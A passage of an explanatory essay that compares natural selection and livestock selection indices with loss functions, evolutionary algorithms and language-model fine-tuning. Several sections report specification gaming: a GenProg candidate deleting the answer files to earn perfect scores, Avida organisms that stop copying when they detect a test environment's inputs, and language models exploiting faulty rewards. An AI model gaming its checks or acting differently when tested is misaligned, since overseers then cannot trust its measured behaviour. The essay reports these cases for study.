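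A loss function is defined before the training step, and the step can fail to lower it. With a learning rate above 0.4, the café program's bill swings further from £5 with each step. Training would have the same guarantee of success only if we ignored the code and defined the loss afterwards as whatever the step had reduced. Every step would then succeed, even if a plus sign typed in place of a minus made the program increase the coded loss.

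A similar guarantee applies to average fitness. Changes in the types' shares change average fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness, which can't be negative. In the wood the variance is 0.25. If long insects went on leaving three offspring and short ones one, the average would rise by a quarter, from 2 offspring to 2.5. Biologists know a genetic version of this result as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and it makes selection look like a process that always raises average fitness.

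But the result leaves out changes in how many offspring each type has. If the wood holds only enough food for two offspring per insect, the average will stay at 2 no matter how many insects are long. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, points out that selection replaces less fit traits with fitter ones but doesn't generally raise the average number of offspring.

### Expected offspring

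Another definition makes fitness partly independent of the result. *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) discusses the proposal that an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, the average number it would leave if the same circumstances recurred many times.

Suppose the wood contains one long insect and one short one. Each will leave four offspring unless a bird eats it first. The long insect has a 60% chance of escaping and the short one a 50% chance, so their expected numbers of offspring are 2.4 and 2. The bird still has a 20% chance of eating only the long insect, in which case the fitter type dies out. Biologists use the term "drift" for such chance departures from the expected result. If fitness means expected number of offspring, the claim that the fitter type will increase can be false, as can the claim that a training step will lower the loss.

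Nothing in the wood computes these expectations, and an expected number of offspring doesn't always predict which type will win. Suppose one type always leaves two offspring, while another leaves three in wet years and one in dry years. If wet and dry years are equally common, both types average two. But after one year of each kind, an insect of the first type has four descendants and an insect of the second has three. When good and bad years affect a whole type at once, the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness wins in the long run. A biologist therefore has to study how the weather varies to say what evolution maximises here, whereas an engineer can look up a loss function in the code.

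### Cause or summary

Expected fitness might still describe evolution without helping to cause it, just as "get the queen out early" describes MICROCHESS. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since 2002, when two papers challenged the usual view that selection is a force acting on populations.

*Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew, 2002) distinguishes the everyday idea of fitness, which it calls vernacular, from the number in biologists' equations. In the everyday sense, an organism is fit if it suits its surroundings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a square peg in a square hole. On Matthen and Ariew's reading, the theory of natural selection makes claims only about populations and can do without the everyday idea.

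Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, denied that selection and drift are forces. They held that biologists who explain a change by selection appeal to the statistical structure of the population, not to the causes acting on its members.

*Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* defends this view by comparing selection to the diffusion of a gas. Suppose the left half of a box contains 100 molecules and the right half contains 20, and each molecule has a 10% chance of crossing in the next second. About ten will go right and two will go left, so the gas spreads out, although nothing pushes any molecule towards the emptier side. The unequal numbers explain the change without any account of the individual collisions.

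In 2007, Shapiro and Sober accused the statistical school of turning selection into an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own, like the loss value within a training step. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* argues in reply that a statistical explanation can be good whether or not selection is also a cause. Sober maintains that at least part of the theory is about causes. He defines selection for a trait as occurring in a population if and only if the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more.

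Both sides can agree that looking like a twig saves a stick insect's life. They dispute whether selection or fitness is a further cause, in addition to the birds and the twigs. Neither view gives fitness the role that the loss function has in training, because a training program uses the loss formula to find the slopes of the loss, and the woods contain no formula for fitness. If fitness does cause evolution, it does so through many local causes that share only their effect on reproduction.

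### One formula for selection and training

The strongest case for treating selection and training alike comes from mathematics. Frank rewrites the Price equation so that it also covers gradient descent, Adam and many other methods:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

For the stick insects, the force is the slope of relative fitness against length. An extra centimetre adds 1 to relative fitness, so the force is 1. The metric is the variance in length, 0.25, and multiplying the force by the metric gives the rise of 0.25 centimetres. "Bias" here means any systematic change that the force doesn't produce. This is broader than implicit bias because it includes changes that an engineer wrote into the code.

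| Process | Force | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness against the trait | variance of the trait | difference between offspring and parents |
| Gradient descent | downhill slope of the loss | learning rate | none |
| The same with a ridge penalty | downhill slope of the loss without the penalty | learning rate | pull towards zero |
| Adam | current downhill slope of the loss | learning rate divided by the typical size of recent slopes | push left over from earlier slopes |

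The noise comes from random events, such as the choice of examples in a small batch.

Variation in a population plays roughly the same role as the learning rate in a training program. If every insect were 11 centimetres long, the variance would be zero and the average length couldn't respond to selection, however useful extra length might be. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on, whereas an engineer can keep the learning rate constant. In the second generation, with shares of 75% and 25%, the variance has fallen to 0.19, and the average length rises by only 0.15.

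But processes described by the same formula don't necessarily have the same goal. Sorting shoes by size, for example, also has a force and a metric. Frank says that the formula is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", and that its value lies in the insight and unity it brings.

The partition also depends on what the analyst counts as performance. If the café program has a ridge penalty, Frank would count its pull towards small prices as bias, because he measures performance without the penalty. If we include the penalty in performance, the same pull is part of the force. Because the formula allows both descriptions, we can't use it to decide whether small prices are part of the goal.

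Frank also proves that, among all changes in the types' shares that are equally large by a suitable measure, the actual change raises average fitness the most. This sounds more like evidence of a goal, but in natural selection fitness is defined from the actual change, so the result would hold whatever change occurred. Similarly, if we worked out a driver's preferences entirely from the roads she took, we would find that she always took the best route.

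Frank himself acknowledges that most learning algorithms compute the next state from the current state and a given rule, whereas the Price equation derives the rule from the two states. He does write that biological processes "implicitly calculate" how fitness depends on traits, but the word "implicitly" is important. The births and deaths in the wood change the average length by exactly the covariance, without anything calculating the covariance first.

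### Biases that fitness does not mention

Evolution can have implicit biases even if it has no loss function. Populations can show systematic preferences that don't come from any advantage in survival or reproduction. Biologists have found these by analysing the process from outside, as machine learning researchers did with the implicit biases of training.

Biologists often explain why some organisms become simpler by pointing to the burden of maintaining complex structures, which resembles an explicit regularizer. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) examines whether selection would favor simpler or more complex organisms without that burden.

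The simulated organisms sense three features of their surroundings and respond with three traits. A grid of numbers determines each organism's response, and the organism's complexity is the number of entries in the grid that aren't fixed at zero, up to nine. A second grid determines the best response, and the environment's complexity is measured from that grid in the same way. In each generation, the organisms receive a random cue, and those that respond nearly correctly multiply fastest, apart from some random noise. The simulation therefore scores organisms by a formula, as evolutionary algorithms do, but the formula doesn't include complexity. The simulation ran for 1,000 generations, with 2,000 organisms at each level of complexity and no mutation.

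In any one generation, the fittest organism was usually among the most complex. But over 100 runs for each environment, the organisms that took over usually matched the environment's complexity. In an environment of complexity five, for example, organisms of complexity five tended to take over. The most complex organisms were fitting the current cue or noise, and those that did best in one generation tended to do much worse in the next.

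A group can lose to another even if it always contains the fittest individual. Suppose a complex group is divided equally between two types, with fitnesses of 1.8 and 0.2 that swap in the next generation. A simple group has a fitness of 1.1 in both generations. After two generations, each complex type has multiplied by 1.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, while the simple group has multiplied by 1.21. The complex group contained the fittest type in both generations, but the type that was fittest in the second had become rare during the first.

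Rappeport and Nitzan describe this as implicit regularization. They found the same pattern with polynomials and a looser one with small neural networks. One could object that selection was favouring only long-run fitness, since the organism with the best average fitness also tended to have the matching complexity. On that view, the preference for matching complexity was part of long-run fitness, and it looks like an addition only when fitness is measured one generation at a time.

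Their second result is harder to explain away. Simple organisms did best at first because they were fitter on average and the complex groups needed time for their best members to become common. When the correct responses kept changing before this could happen, organisms simpler than the environment stayed in the lead. The more complex groups may have contained a better organism for every environment, but selection was too slow to spread it before the environment changed again.

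Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh found another such preference in 2005 by applying statistical physics to evolution. In a small population, chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member. Suppose one genotype leaves 1% more offspring than each of ten others, and rare mutations turn any genotype into any other with equal probability. In a standard model with 101 organisms, the time a population spends at each genotype is proportional to that genotype's fitness to the power of 100. The best genotype then has a weight of 2.7 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the population has the best genotype only 21% of the time. With 1,001 organisms, the figure is over 99.9%.

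The small population is usually at a worse genotype because worse genotypes outnumber better ones, although their number gives no organism more offspring. Sella and Hirsh showed that the long-run result maximises free fitness, which is the average logarithm of fitness plus a term that is larger when the probability is spread over more genotypes. This term grows as the population shrinks. Free fitness resembles the modified loss for gradient descent, whose extra penalty grows with the step size. In both cases, an analyst derived a function that describes the process better than the original score does, but nothing in the process computes that function.

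### Selecting for one of two traits that always go together

Jerry Fodor, whose theory of thought Dennett was attacking with the chess program, doubted that selection without a mind could favour one trait over another that always accompanies it. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor (2008) imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, not roots, because she has price in mind. If flowers with short roots began to sell better, she would breed those.

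If frogs snap at small black dots in a place where all the dots are flies, catching flies and catching black dots are the same behaviour and provide the same meals. Fodor argues that to say selection favoured this behaviour because it caught flies, we have to know what would have happened if many of the dots had been pellets. He thinks only the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or laws about which traits outcompete others, could determine that.

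Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor doubts that there are general laws about which traits are advantageous, because a trait's value depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green hides an animal only against a green background, and it may hide the animal from mates as well as from predators. He concludes that the theory of natural selection can't explain why populations have the traits they do.

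Sober replied to a later version of the argument, which Fodor wrote with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. When animals with hearts replaced animals without them, there was selection *of* both traits, since both became more common. There was selection *for* pumping only, because pumping caused the animals to survive and the noise did not. A biologist could check this by muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. Similarly, if two genes always occur together, a laboratory can disable each separately.

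Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy containing large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. The holes between the toy's levels get smaller towards the bottom, so after some shaking only green balls reach the lowest level. Although the toy has no mind, it sorts the balls by size and not by colour.

He also rejects the argument that there can't be laws because circumstances matter so much. The gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the mass and position of every other body, but there is still a law of gravity. His biological example is Ronald Fisher's model of the ratio of males to females. Suppose a generation has 60 males and 20 females, who produce 100 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 1.7 offspring and females average 5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection will favour parents who have daughters.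 This holds in any population that meets the model's conditions, including imaginary ones.

Fodor replied that we know the toy would let a small red ball through because we know how the toy works, and that no law of selection is involved. But this seems to concede the main point, because if a mechanism's structure can determine what would have happened, selection requires neither a mind nor a general law about traits.

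According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the philosopher Karen Neander argued that the frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. The system can't detect whether those things are nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting nutrition.

A trait can be selected for more than one effect, though. The same entry describes antelopes whose altered haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, eat richer grass, resist disease and leave more young. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so there was selection for all of them. Sober's distinction excludes side effects such as the thumping of the heart, but it doesn't identify one effect in a causal chain as the trait's purpose.

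### Does a written loss answer Fodor?

The maze program that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which trains only in mazes with red doors, raises the same problem as the frog. But its training includes code that gives a reward for reaching a door, and the frog's history has no equivalent. The code would still reward reaching a door if someone painted the doors blue. So there is a fact about whether training rewards reaching doors or reaching red things, and we can find it without looking into a mind.

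The code for a loss, like the holes in Sober's toy, settles what is selected for by determining what would happen in other cases. Frogs' eyes and birds' appetites do the same. A written loss has the advantage that an engineer can read it, whereas a biologist may have to disable genes one at a time to learn what selection favored.

The written reward still doesn't determine whether the trained program will seek doors or red things. That depends on factors such as whether colour is easier to learn than shape. The implicit biases of training therefore matter most in the cases that worried Fodor.

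A written loss can also specify less than its designers suppose. In the clothing example, the cross-entropy function compares the network's scores with a number that stands for a type of clothing. If every boot in the pictures stood on a wooden floor, the function would not distinguish labelling boots from labelling floors. The difference would lie in what the people who labelled the pictures had in mind, so they would be in Granny's position.

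Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for also helps to sort the implicit biases. The café program ends with small prices, but among prices that balance the bill, small ones have no lower loss than large ones. Their smallness doesn't cause the program to keep them, so there is selection of small prices but not selection for them. With the sharpness limit, however, training moves away from sharply curved regions because the curvature makes its steps unstable. In Sober's causal sense, training therefore selects for gentler curvature, even though the loss has no term for it.

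### When evolution can have goals

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists are justified in talking about goals. He distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a bird sings to attract a mate, from treating selection itself as an agent, as when she says that Mother Nature chose the song.

Okasha thinks we can be justified in talking about an organism's goals if its traits have unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. A bird's wings, eyes and nest-building all help it to leave offspring, so it makes sense to ask what each of them is for. This condition can fail because some genes spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even though they harm the animal. The animal's parts then serve conflicting goals.

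He is more sceptical about Mother Nature. Selection would resemble a rational chooser only if it reliably picked the best option by some consistent standard, and often it does not. In Fisher's model, having daughters is the better strategy while females are scarce, but the advantage shrinks as more parents have daughters, and it disappears when the sexes are equally common. Selection favours the more successful parents at every stage, but no strategy is best throughout, and the average number of offspring need not rise.

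Ordinary supervised training meets this requirement more easily than selection does. The café program scores every pair of prices against the same £5 bill, which doesn't change when the program adopts new prices. But selection, which has no written goal, produced birds whose traits work together towards reproduction, while training with a written loss often produces an image classifier that isn't pursuing anything.

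## Breeding and evolutionary algorithms, where fitness is computed

Farmers also select which animals reproduce, and many use a formula to do it. A dairy farmer can look up a score for each available bull and choose the highest-scoring one to father the next generation of cows. Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs that do much the same with robot designs, neural networks or other programs. They score a population of candidates, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. Engineers call the score "fitness". A biologist can work out a stick insect's fitness by counting its offspring, but a breeder or engineer has the score before the offspring exist and uses it to help choose the parents.

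### The selection index

A breeder who looked only at butterfat might end up with cows that give rich milk but rarely become pregnant. A selection index combines several traits into one number. A researcher named Smith introduced the idea for plants in 1936, according to Kodak and Nagy (2019), in *Historical overview of the selection indices applied in pig breeding*, and Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, adapted it for livestock. For two traits, the method uses these formulas:

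merit = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂

index = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Merit is what the breeder wants to improve. Each g is an animal's genetic value for a trait, and each a is the money that one more unit of the trait would bring in. Nobody can observe genetic values directly, so the breeder ranks animals by the index, which uses measurements x. To choose the weights b, the breeder needs to know the economic value of each trait, how much the measurements vary, how heritable the traits are, and how they correlate.

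If the traits are unrelated, each weight is the trait's economic value times its heritability, which is the share of the measured variation that is genetic. Suppose one trait is worth $10 a unit and has a heritability of 0.1, while another is worth $4 a unit and has a heritability of 0.5. Their weights are 1 and 2. The less valuable trait counts for more in the index because a good score on it is better evidence of good genes. Merit is like a stated objective, and the index like a coded objective that the breeder builds because merit can't be measured directly.

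The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) describes Net Merit, the main index for American dairy cattle. Statisticians predict how much of each trait a bull will pass on, compared with an average bull. They multiply each prediction by a dollar value and add up the results. One example bull scores $1,171, almost half of it from 114 extra pounds of butterfat at $5.01 a pound.

Grazing farms use a different set of values. Their cows need to calve in season, so fertility is worth more to them. Here are two invented bulls that differ in three traits, with the real dollar values from both indexes:

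| | Bull A | Bull B | Net Merit value | Grazing Merit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfat (pounds) | +60 | +65 | $5.01 | $5.11 |
| Productive life (months) | +4 | +2 | $30 | $17 |
| Daughters' pregnancy rate (points) | −2 | +2 | $6 | $17.30 |
| **Net Merit** | **$409** | **$398** | | |
| **Grazing Merit** | **$340** | **$401** | | |

A farmer who follows Net Merit will choose bull A, and one who follows Grazing Merit will choose bull B. The value of the score affects which bull is chosen. If a clerk added $20 to bull B's Net Merit by mistake, bull B would father the calves, although neither bull had changed. In the three-class example of gradient training, by contrast, replacing the loss value of 1.41 with zero did not change the update. Only the differences between scores matter to the farmer, though, so adding $1,000 to every bull's score would not change the choice.

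Because the score is computed before reproduction, selection can also fail to favor the higher-scoring candidate. If Bull A died before fathering a calf, the lower-scoring bull would leave more offspring. In the Price equation, by contrast, a type that increases its share is fitter by definition.

Selection by a written score still has effects that the score doesn't reward. Net Merit gives a positive value to daughters' pregnancy rate, yet USDA expects selection on the index to lower that rate by about 0.2 points per decade, probably because cows bred for high yields tend to be less fertile. A related index for farms that sell milk to cheesemakers subtracts two cents for every extra pound of milk, since cheesemakers pay for the fat and protein, but young cows that score well on it tend to carry genes for more milk. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* higher milk volume, even though the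 formula selects slightly against it.

Better predictions have had another side effect in breeding. Kodak and Nagy report that a newer statistical method, which also uses records of an animal's relatives, produced 55% more genetic progress than the older index for traits with low heritability, but increased inbreeding faster. Relatives share records, so they tend to get similar scores and reach the top of the list together. Inbreeding rose even though the score did not reward kinship and nobody had told the breeders to mate related animals.

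### Writing a fitness function

In an evolutionary algorithm, an engineer writes a fitness function into the program to compute the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this function to the aims of a horse breeder and says it reflects the researcher's goal. It also describes several cases in which a fitness function reflected that goal badly. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Tall, rigid creatures took over because they could reach a high speed by falling. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

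A case from software repair shows that a wrong score can change which candidates reproduce. GenProg evolves changes to faulty software, and researchers had it score each candidate by comparing the candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all its peers, whose software was still broken.

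Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, used an evolutionary algorithm to ask what it takes for a system to have goals. The animats were simulated creatures with two sensors, two motors and at most four other elements in their brains. Blocks fell towards them one at a time. An animat scored a point for catching a block of size 1 or avoiding one of size 3, and higher-scoring animats were more likely to reproduce. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations each, and 13 produced animats with perfect scores.

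Albantakis accepts that "trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes a perfect animat's behaviour exactly, but points out that it simply restates the rule the experimenter used to select the animats. In seven of the 13 successful populations, signals passed through the animats' brains in one direction, while in the other six some elements also fed signals back to each other. Albantakis argues that only a brain of the second type can be a unified thing for which a goal could mean something. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, and someone who shares Dennett's view would say that equally successful behaviour deserves the same description. Even without the theory, the score can't show which animats have goals of their own, because it was the same for both types.

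### Updating a language model from scores alone

Many evolutionary algorithms use scores to decide which candidates to copy. An evolution strategy combines all the candidates into one update, and the scores determine how much each contributes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters:

1. The program makes 30 versions of the model by adding random noise to all its parameters.
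2. Each version answers the training questions, and the program scores the answers.
3. The program subtracts the mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It multiplies each version's noise by that version's standardised score, averages the results, and adds a multiple of this average to the original model.

The evolution strategy therefore updates the model by adding the noise that raised the score and subtracting the noise that lowered it. GRPO, the method behind the coin-flip experiments, standardises rewards in the same way, but it needs the gradient of the answers' probabilities, whereas an evolution strategy doesn't calculate any gradients.

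The café bill shows how this can work. Start with both prices at zero and try changing each by £1 in either direction. (A negative price makes no sense in a café, but the arithmetic still works.) The score is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better:

| Tea | Cake | Bill for one tea and two cakes | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0 | £1 | −8.0 | 0.72 |
| −£1 | £0 | −£1 | −18.0 | −0.54 |
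| £0 | £1 | £2 | −4.5 | 1.16 |
| £0 | −£1 | −£2 | −24.5 | −1.35 |

Weighting the four changes by their standardised scores and averaging them moves the prices to about £0.31 and £0.63. The cake price moves twice as far as the tea price, which is the direction gradient descent takes. But the update depends on the recorded scores, so if a fault changed the −4.5 to −24.5, raising and lowering the cake price would seem equally bad, and the cake price wouldn't move.

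Thirty random directions cover only a tiny part of the possibilities in a model with billions of parameters, so researchers had expected the method to fail at that scale. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. GRPO raised it by 21.4 points and PPO by 17.9, even though the researchers tuned their settings separately for each model.

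They then rewarded a model solely for how close its answers were in length to the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary colour. Without a strong enough KL penalty, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The model trained with the evolution strategy did not, even though it had no such penalty. In runs with nearly equal rewards, the evolution strategy also moved the model only about half as far from its original behaviour as GRPO did, measured by KL divergence.

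One possible reason is that the program scores only noisy versions of the model it is updating, never the model itself, so it improves their average score. Suppose one set of parameters scores 10 but averages 4 with noise, while another scores 8 and averages 7 with noise. The evolution strategy would favour the second set, although the first has the higher written score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that answers which exploit a faulty reward tend to sit on narrow peaks like the first, but they don't yet have direct evidence for this. If they are right, the method has an implicit bias towards broad peaks, and the size of the noise controls its strength.

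### Programs that copy themselves

Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulated world of computer programs, has no fitness function. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes starting it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions and take turns running. Random errors change some of the copies. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, usually the oldest first.

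Tierra's reaper moves a program towards the front of its queue if the program makes many errors. The error count is the nearest thing in Tierra to a score, and it affects how long a program survives, but it doesn't measure how well the program reproduces. A program that ran without errors but never copied itself would leave no descendants.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Ray traced one kind to a single mutation in the marker that shows where the copying code begins. The mutated program read this marker as its own end and measured itself as 45 instructions long, so it produced daughters without any copying code. These daughters could reproduce only by running the copying code of an 80-instruction neighbour. Programs that resisted parasites also evolved, and some took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

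Ray thought that a written fitness function would have prevented such surprises, because organisms could not then "invent their own fitness functions". In Tierra, the traits that help a program succeed depend on its neighbours. For example, being short helps a parasite surrounded by hosts but is fatal to one on its own.

In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, Gregor and Besse (2021) also argue that evolution with a fixed objective tends to end with a few similar winners, while evolution without one can support many ways of life. They think even the most obvious objective for nature, rewarding individuals for reproducing, would go wrong, because a predator could earn more reward by killing its young and then having more. Leaving out the objective isn't enough to keep evolution producing new things, though. They note that Tierra, which had no fixed objective, eventually stopped doing so.

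Although Tierra has no score, Ray could still use its rules to favour short or long programs. Tierra gives each program processor time in proportion to its length raised to a power that the experimenter chooses. If the power is zero, all programs get equal time, and short ones have an advantage because they can copy themselves sooner. A power of one removes this advantage, and a higher power favours long programs. An engineer can similarly use weight decay to favour small weights without changing the loss.

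Avida, a later system, adds rewards to a world of self-copying programs. According to Kenyon College's *Basics of Avida*, organisms can earn extra resources for reproduction by performing logic operations, and the experimenter can edit the list of rewards. But an organism that performs none of the rewarded tasks can still succeed by copying itself efficiently.

Avida-ED, a teaching version of Avida, defines fitness as the rate at which an organism acquires energy divided by the energy needed to produce an offspring. An organism that gains 20 units a minute and needs 100 units per offspring reproduces every five minutes. If it performs a task that doubles its income, it reproduces every two and a half minutes. The extra energy is a cause of the faster reproduction, while the fitness figure only summarises it, since the organism would reproduce just as fast if nobody calculated the figure.

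### Hiding from a test and tolerating mutations

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations. Faster copying would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it from evolving. Lehman and colleagues report that whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

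Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms then performed them only part of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

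The program computed the mutants' copying rate in the test and used the result to decide which ones to delete. But the process favored organisms that copied slowly in the test and quickly outside it. They spread because they stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, so stopping was selected *for* and was not a side effect. No one had written that preference anywhere, and it defeated the purpose of the test.

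In another Avida experiment, organisms that copied themselves more slowly sometimes outcompeted faster ones. Claus Wilke and colleagues, in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), took 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main type from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster type won when mutations were rare and the slower type won when they were common.

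The slower types could tolerate more mutations. Suppose a fast type produces 150 offspring while a slow type produces 100. If 90% of the fast type's offspring and 95% of the slow type's escape serious damage, the fast type wins 135 to 95. If a higher mutation rate reduces these shares to 40% and 80%, the slow type wins 80 to 60. The researchers called the slower types' success at high mutation rates "survival of the flattest". Caltech, where some of them worked, described the fast type as occupying a high, narrow peak and the slow type a lower but broader one.

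Avida computed rewards for tasks, and the researchers measured copying rates, but the program did not score tolerance of mutations. At high mutation rates, selection favoured tolerance because tolerant organisms left more working descendants. An evolution strategy may end up on broad peaks for a similar reason, although its noise takes the place of mutation and a written score determines the update. Gradient descent can also settle in flatter regions, but it does so because of the size of its steps.

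### Whose goal is the score?

People write scores to get something they want, so the goal can reasonably be attributed to them. Net Merit is in dollars because farmers want profitable cows; profit is not the cows' own goal. When a higher score no longer serves what people want, they change the formula, which they would have no reason to do if a high score were the goal in itself. Dairy breeders favoured large cows for many years, until research showed that the index should count size as a cost because large cows eat more. Net Merit now deducts $57 for each point on its body-weight scale. The 2025 revision also gave more weight to butterfat and less to protein because prices had changed.

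The researchers who develop reinforcement learning methods also want high rewards, but a high reward on one particular task is seldom all they want. Someone could write a program by hand to win many old video games, but it would be of little interest to them. They want methods that learn quickly, use less computing power and work on many different tasks. The reward in a game helps them measure progress towards those goals, as Net Merit helps a farmer estimate profit.

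A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, develops a similar idea into a theory of functions. An AI system has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. The paper is about what the internal states of AI systems represent, but its account of functions can also apply to training.

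According to the paper, a part can have a function that nobody knows about if it helps the whole do what people use it for. This is its answer to the objection that engineers rarely know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can't have intended those parts to do anything. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The plates help it survive, so the paper counts forming them as the minerals' function.

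The rival view is that functions come from history. If a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs catch flies by carrying information about the flies, then carrying that information is its function in frogs today. Some philosophers extend this view to AI, arguing that training can give parts of a model functions by preserving whatever helped the model succeed. On this view, a selection process can produce things with purposes that the designers of the process never had.

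Ofria's organisms support the historical view. Their response to the test inputs existed because it had saved their ancestors from deletion, and it worked against Ofria's aim. If we considered only his intentions, we would have to call the response useless or faulty, and we could not explain why so many organisms had it. The deployment view suits the chatbot better, because someone who wants to know whether it is working properly today usually cares more about its answers than about its training.

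Neither view implies that selection itself has a goal just because its products have functions. The historical view applies to a training procedure only if there has been selection among procedures. There has been, since engineers have tried many update rules, batch sizes and learning rates, and have tended to keep those that produced good models. If they kept large steps partly because the hidden penalty of those steps improves accuracy on new data, then on the historical view that penalty has a function in training.

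The deployment view also leads to this result. An engineer who wants a model that works well on new data may use large steps without knowing about the hidden penalty, just as the Romans used their concrete without knowing about the plates. If the penalty contributes to the accuracy the engineer wants, it has a deployment function, even though it is not in the loss. A bias that makes the model worse would have no such function, even if training reliably produced it.
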